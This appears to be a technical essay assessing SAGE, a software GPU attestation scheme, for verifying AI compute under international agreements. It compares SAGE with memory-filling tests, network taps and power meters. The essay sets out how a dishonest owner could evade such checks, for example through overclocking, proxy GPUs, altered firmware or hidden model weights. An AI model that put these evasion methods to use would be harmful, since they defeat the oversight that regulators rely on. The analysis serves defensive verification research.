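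If the timed check holds, the key exchange should remain secure against a hostile driver, which could delay or alter messages but not forge them. Memory contents probably would not stay secret from such a driver. A user who needs that secrecy must either trust the driver or find a way to run the driver inside the enclave.

### Running costs and unsupported workloads

Most of the overhead after attestation comes from copying data and launching kernels. Data arrive in a part of GPU memory that the host can access, and SAGE then copies them into its own allocation. Ivanov and colleagues measured about 2.2 milliseconds per gigabyte for this copy. Launching through SAGE added less than 5% to the run time of kernels that took longer than 14.24 milliseconds, and the overhead is proportionally larger for shorter kernels. The slides report an overhead of less than 13% for a small neural network that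 runs as three kernels.

These measurements leave out encryption and decryption because SAGE lets the user choose the method. Anyone who uses SAGE to keep data secret can't avoid that overhead. The launch figures also leave out the attestation itself. In the preprint, multiplying two 6,400 × 6,400 matrices took 215 million clock cycles with or without SAGE, but the checksum that ran first took 757 million. For 320 × 320 matrices, the checksum took about 15,000 times as long as the multiplication.

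The number of kernels that can run after one check therefore matters. The security analysis in the 2023 paper requires a new root of trust before the user runs another kernel. The paper's overview, however, shows SAGE handling repeated commands to transfer and run code. Both could be right if a check remains valid as long as SAGE's own kernel stays on the GPU, but the paper does not state this explicitly.

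Much AI software would not run on SAGE without changes. Libraries such as TensorFlow divide work between the CPU and the GPU, and Ivanov and colleagues list support for them as an open problem. The published code is a set of separate demonstrations. According to the code page, the SGX part only illustrates how to build SAGE as an enclave application. The paper reports no timing for the whole sequence, from the first challenge to an encrypted result.

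### Hijacking a kernel after launch

Even if all these steps work, a load-time check does not protect the kernel while it runs, as Lindenmeier and colleagues pointed out in July 2026. A GPU function stores its return address at a predictable place in memory. Malicious input that overflows a nearby buffer can overwrite this address and send the kernel to different code without changing the kernel's instructions or their hash.

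The researchers' own system, WarpGuard, records the path each warp takes through the kernel and compares it with a map of permitted paths. One record usually covers the whole warp. The researchers reproduced an attack in which an overflow diverted a kernel into a function it should never have called, and WarpGuard detected the illegal jump. Recording every block of code slowed eight AI workloads by factors of 15.5 to 120. Recording only the entry to each function reduced the slowdown to factors of 1.9 to 6.9.

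WarpGuard cannot replace SAGE, because it trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime. Lindenmeier and colleagues object that SAGE does not connect the GPU's attestation to the program on the CPU, where an attacker could substitute one legitimate kernel for another. This objection is only partly fair, because SAGE's enclave issues the launch commands and authenticates them with the shared key. An attacker outside the enclave therefore cannot make the substitution, though a bug in the enclave's own code could still allow it.

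Combining the two approaches in future hardware may be difficult. Lindenmeier and colleagues recommend that GPUs stop executing code from writable memory, which would prevent attackers from injecting new code. This change would also disable SAGE's self-modifying checksum unless the manufacturer made an exception for it.

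## What SAGE can and cannot do for AI compute verification

SAGE protects a user's program from hostile software on the same machine. AI governance poses almost the opposite problem, because the verifier wants to know what the machine's owner is running, which the owner may want to hide. Later work on AI verification mentions SAGE only briefly, so anyone judging its value for governance must reason from its published assumptions and measurements.

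### What a verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Such a rule might require a state to test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain before deploying it widely. They divide the verifier's task into four parts:

- confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared computations
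- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as acceptable test results
- account for all computing in known data centres
- rule out hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of chips.

Security features inside the chips could provide this information. Secure boot and confidential computing could make a chip log traces of its activity for confidential analysis, which would support what Baker and colleagues call hardware-backed workload certificates. They warn that chips with weak security may need replacing. Another proposal, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a separate processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it can check the chip's traffic against the declared use. Some such devices could be fitted to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around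 the chip.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya writes that AI hardware has lead times of years and argues that a verification system should take weeks or months to deploy. A method like SAGE is attractive mainly because it needs no new parts in the GPU.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is more hopeful about hardware. Companies such as Apple and Google already use TEEs to prove to customers that the companies cannot read their data, and an auditor could run much the same checks. She thinks the biggest obstacle is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware itself.

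### The chip owner as the attacker

SAGE treats the machine's owner as a defender. But under an AI agreement, the owner is the prover, the party that must show it follows the rules. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which a government and all its domestic companies cheat together.

The 2022 preprint came somewhat closer to this setting. In it, Ivanov and colleagues gave the attacker physical access to everything except the inside of the GPU chip, so he could eavesdrop on the bus and the host's memory. But they still assumed that the verifier knows the GPU's exact configuration and that the attacker has no access to a faster GPU, and a dishonest owner can break both assumptions.

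An owner might be able to hide an attack by running the GPU slightly faster than the verifier expects. If run time is inversely proportional to clock speed, a clock 0.73% faster would cancel the whole delay from the added instruction in SAGE's simulated attack. The verifier could base the time limit on the chip's highest officially supported speed, but an owner who controls the firmware, voltage and cooling might exceed it. Altered firmware would be a more serious problem, because SAGE assumes that the firmware is sound.

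An owner can also run a proxy on faster GPUs in the same building. The proxy only has to produce the same checksum as SAGE's code, so it can skip the self-modifying step and use whatever instructions run fastest on those GPUs.

SGX is another weak point because researchers have repeatedly broken it and similar TEEs, including through cheap physical attacks on the memory bus. The enclave also needs a trustworthy clock. Ivanov and colleagues say that the CPU measures the time but don't explain how the enclave would detect a host that interferes with the measurement.

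Even a genuine pass would answer only a small part of the verifier's question. SAGE does not give a GPU an identity, so a pass shows that some sufficiently fast device computed the checksum, but not which one. The hash of the user's kernel also gives the verifier little information about the kernel's purpose, since training and inference can share the same matrix-multiplication kernel. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which more than 90% of a language model's floating-point operations involve matrix multiplication. To distinguish training from inference, the verifier would need the whole sequence of kernels and information about their data.

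SAGE also leaves most of the GPU's memory unchecked. The checksum covers about 2 MB at most, while the A100s in the experiments have 40 GB. The rest could hold the weights of an undeclared model, ready for use once the approved job ends. Ivanov and colleagues write that a user whose job has finished no longer cares whether the GPU stays trustworthy, but this matters a great deal to a governance verifier because the owner can cheat between approved jobs.

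SAGE does not cover denial of service, but this matters less for AI compute verification because an agreement can treat refusal itself as a violation, as Baker and colleagues note.

### Checking a whole fleet

SAGE's false-alarm rate of about 0.5% is tolerable for one user with one GPU. In a fleet of 10,000 honest GPUs, it would produce about 50 false alarms in every round of checks.

Checking a random sample reduces the work. Cankaya gives the standard formula for the chance of finding at least one violation in n checks, where p is the share of violations:

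P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of GPUs have been tampered with, a verifier that checks 3,000 has a 95% chance of catching at least one. That sample would contain about three tampered GPUs, but checking it with SAGE would also produce about 15 false alarms. Most of the accusations would be wrong, even if SAGE caught every tampered GPU.

SAGE handles false alarms by repeating the test. If false alarms are independent, a second run would reduce the 15 to fewer than one in ten rounds. However, a dishonest owner whose GPU failed because it was running altered code could run the clean version the second time. Longer checks also reduce false alarms, as Ivanov and colleagues point out, but they give a faster proxy more time to gain on the honest GPU. Cankaya points out that a cheat can pass off a detected anomaly as a malfunction, yet an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction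 as a violation. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate alarms.

The verifier also has to compute the expected answers. At 102 seconds per check on the Intel processor, checking 100,000 GPUs would take 10.2 million seconds, or about 118 CPU-days, per round. The version that combines self-modifying code with full GPU use would take more than seven CPU-years. The simpler version is manageable if the work is spread over the GPUs' own hosts, since a server with eight GPUs would need about 14 minutes. But this puts the verifier's work back on the owner's machines.

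Sending every GPU the same challenge would save work, but one GPU could then send its answer to the rest. It might be better for the inspector to bring a trusted A100, which could compute each expected answer in about half a second, or all 100,000 in roughly 14 hours.

The checks would also interrupt ordinary work, because SAGE needs all of a GPU's registers and the running job has to stop and save its state. Half a second per hour is a negligible share of one GPU's time, but in a large training run GPUs wait for one another's results, so pausing one can delay many others.

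### SAGE alongside hardware attestation

SAGE could still be useful as an addition to hardware attestation, because a stolen manufacturer's key would not by itself defeat SAGE. Ivanov and colleagues make the stronger claim that one secure method is enough.

That would be true if both methods tested the same property of the same GPU and the verifier required both to pass, but they test different things. If an attacker steals an attestation key and installs altered firmware, the hardware check could pass, and so could SAGE's, because SAGE assumes that the firmware is sound. If the hardware method is secure but someone finds a shortcut through SAGE's checksum, NVIDIA's report would still be correct, but it does not identify the kernel.

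An owner could also obtain the hardware report from one GPU and the checksum from another. To prevent this, the GPU would have to sign SAGE's session key with its own attestation key, or provide some equivalent link. Combining the two methods would make cheating harder, but one secure method would not necessarily be enough.

The combination is also unavailable on the A100, the chip SAGE was built for, because the A100 lacks NVIDIA's full confidential computing feature. Ivanov and colleagues expect that small changes would extend SAGE to the Volta and Turing generations, but both are older than the A100's Ampere generation. Extending SAGE to newer chips would require a new study of their instruction format and timing.

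SAGE's verifier could instead run on an inspector's own computer, connected to the GPU by PCIe. This would remove the need for SGX, give the verifier a reliable clock, and keep the delay short, which a remote inspector could not do. If the inspector's computer had sole control of the GPU, though, it could reset the GPU and load the approved code itself. The remaining threats would be altered firmware and hardware, which SAGE does not address. The method would therefore help most where the owner still runs the machine and the inspector can attach only a small trusted device. Nobody appears to have built such a version.

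### Tests that fill the GPU's memory

Other researchers have designed timed tests specifically for governance. Monfared and colleagues cite SAGE only in passing, for the case where a trusted enclave sits next to an untrusted GPU. They focus on the harder case where neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted, and test whether the GPU is busy rather than which code it is running.

Their most distinctive test occupies the GPU's memory. The verifier has the GPU store a large block of random data, which the owner cannot compress. The verifier then sends fresh random numbers at unpredictable moments, and the GPU must combine them with the stored data in a hash that reads memory in a scattered order. If the owner has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the reads must cross the much slower PCIe bus.

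On an H100 with a 60 GB block, the researchers made 550 measurements and found a gap of more than 350 milliseconds between response times for local and off-chip data. When they ran a 72-billion-parameter language model at the same time, part of the block spilled into host memory and the response was visibly late. Between challenges, the test used little power and barely slowed other work. The obvious drawback is that an honest owner would lose most of the GPU's memory to the block, since an H100 typically has 80 GB.

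The gap is large, but it isn't yet a reliable way to detect violations. Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold and report no rates of false alarms or missed violations. They kept the off-chip data in host memory, but a dishonest owner might keep it on a neighbouring GPU connected by NVLink, which is much faster than PCIe. They also acknowledge that an identical GPU could respond in place of the one under test. This would be a serious loophole in an agreement that limits the number of chips in use.

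The researchers also tried puzzles that load the processor continuously: searches for rare hash values, long chains of calculations that must run in order, and large matrix multiplications. Language models running on the same GPU delayed the answers, so the puzzles reveal competing work. However, the puzzles also slowed legitimate work and raised power use. The hash search also needs many samples because its solution times vary widely.

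Memory exhaustion is a stricter form of the memory test that leaves no room for hidden data. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with data that cannot be compressed, then asks for random pieces under a deadline. If the answers are correct and on time, the old contents must be gone. Cankaya lists SAGE as related to these methods, though SAGE leaves most of the device memory untouched.

The engineering firm behind Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tried this approach on a server tray with H200 GPUs. Sending the data over the network would be slow, so the machine generates it from a seed. Each memory location n receives a label computed from the labels of earlier locations, p₁ to p_k:

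L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(p_k))

A cheat could discard a label and recompute it when asked. The test prevents this if recomputing a label takes more hashes than the machine can perform before the deadline. At a measured speed of 40.9 million hashes per second, the CPU can compute 40,900 hashes before a 1-millisecond deadline. The designers therefore chose labels that take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute.

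This protection requires many intermediate labels that the machine later discards. One large graph for 130 GiB of memory would have taken about 61 hours to compute. Dividing the memory into smaller graphs made the job much faster. Based on the H200 measurements, Amodo Design estimates that it would take 43 minutes for a tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system. These figures are corrected, because the firm's original analysis left out part of the security requirement.

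Disks are much slower. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second averaged 160 MiB per second over a full write. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 tray could take more than 24 hours. Keeping disks outside the monitored machines would avoid this delay.

The 1-millisecond deadline would also give a cheat ample time to fetch a label from another server. Cankaya puts a round trip to another server's memory at 1 to 2 microseconds on a fast data-centre network. The inspector would therefore have to disconnect the machines or wipe all of them at once. Even then, a successful wipe shows only that the memory was clean at that moment, and the owner could load a forbidden model an hour later.

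### Network taps and power meters

Cankaya's design treats memory tests as optional and relies mainly on network taps, devices that copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. The taps send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, while the owner keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to an isolated on-site facility. Computers there repeat the original calculation and check that the result matches the recorded output. They can then check whether the work was training or inference and whether it used an approved model.

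Each side brings its own computers to the facility, and the result leaves only if they agree, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Simple optical parts, which both sides can inspect, control which way data flows. An inspector using SAGE, by contrast, has to trust the CPU's enclave and the GPU's firmware, and learns much less about the work.

The design requires heavy physical security. Guards, cameras and inspections must ensure that no cable bypasses the taps, and shielding or jamming must limit hidden radio and power-line signals. Repeating a calculation exactly also requires records of details such as the batch size, since these affect rounding. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft, and several parts still need to be built and tested. It is more promising than SAGE for an agreement between rivals because it assumes a dishonest owner, but its security is unproven.

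Power meters could provide a separate check on the total amount of computing. Baker and colleagues propose comparing a data centre's declared work with an estimate based on physical measurements such as power use. A meter records continuously, so it could reveal work between SAGE's brief checks, but it can't identify the code. The verifier also needs to predict how much power an efficient version of the declared work would use, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. If the prediction is too high, an owner could hide extra work by keeping total power use within the predicted amount.

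Taps and meters work only where someone has installed them, so Baker and colleagues propose using whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff to find undeclared data centres. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how well they keep the secret.
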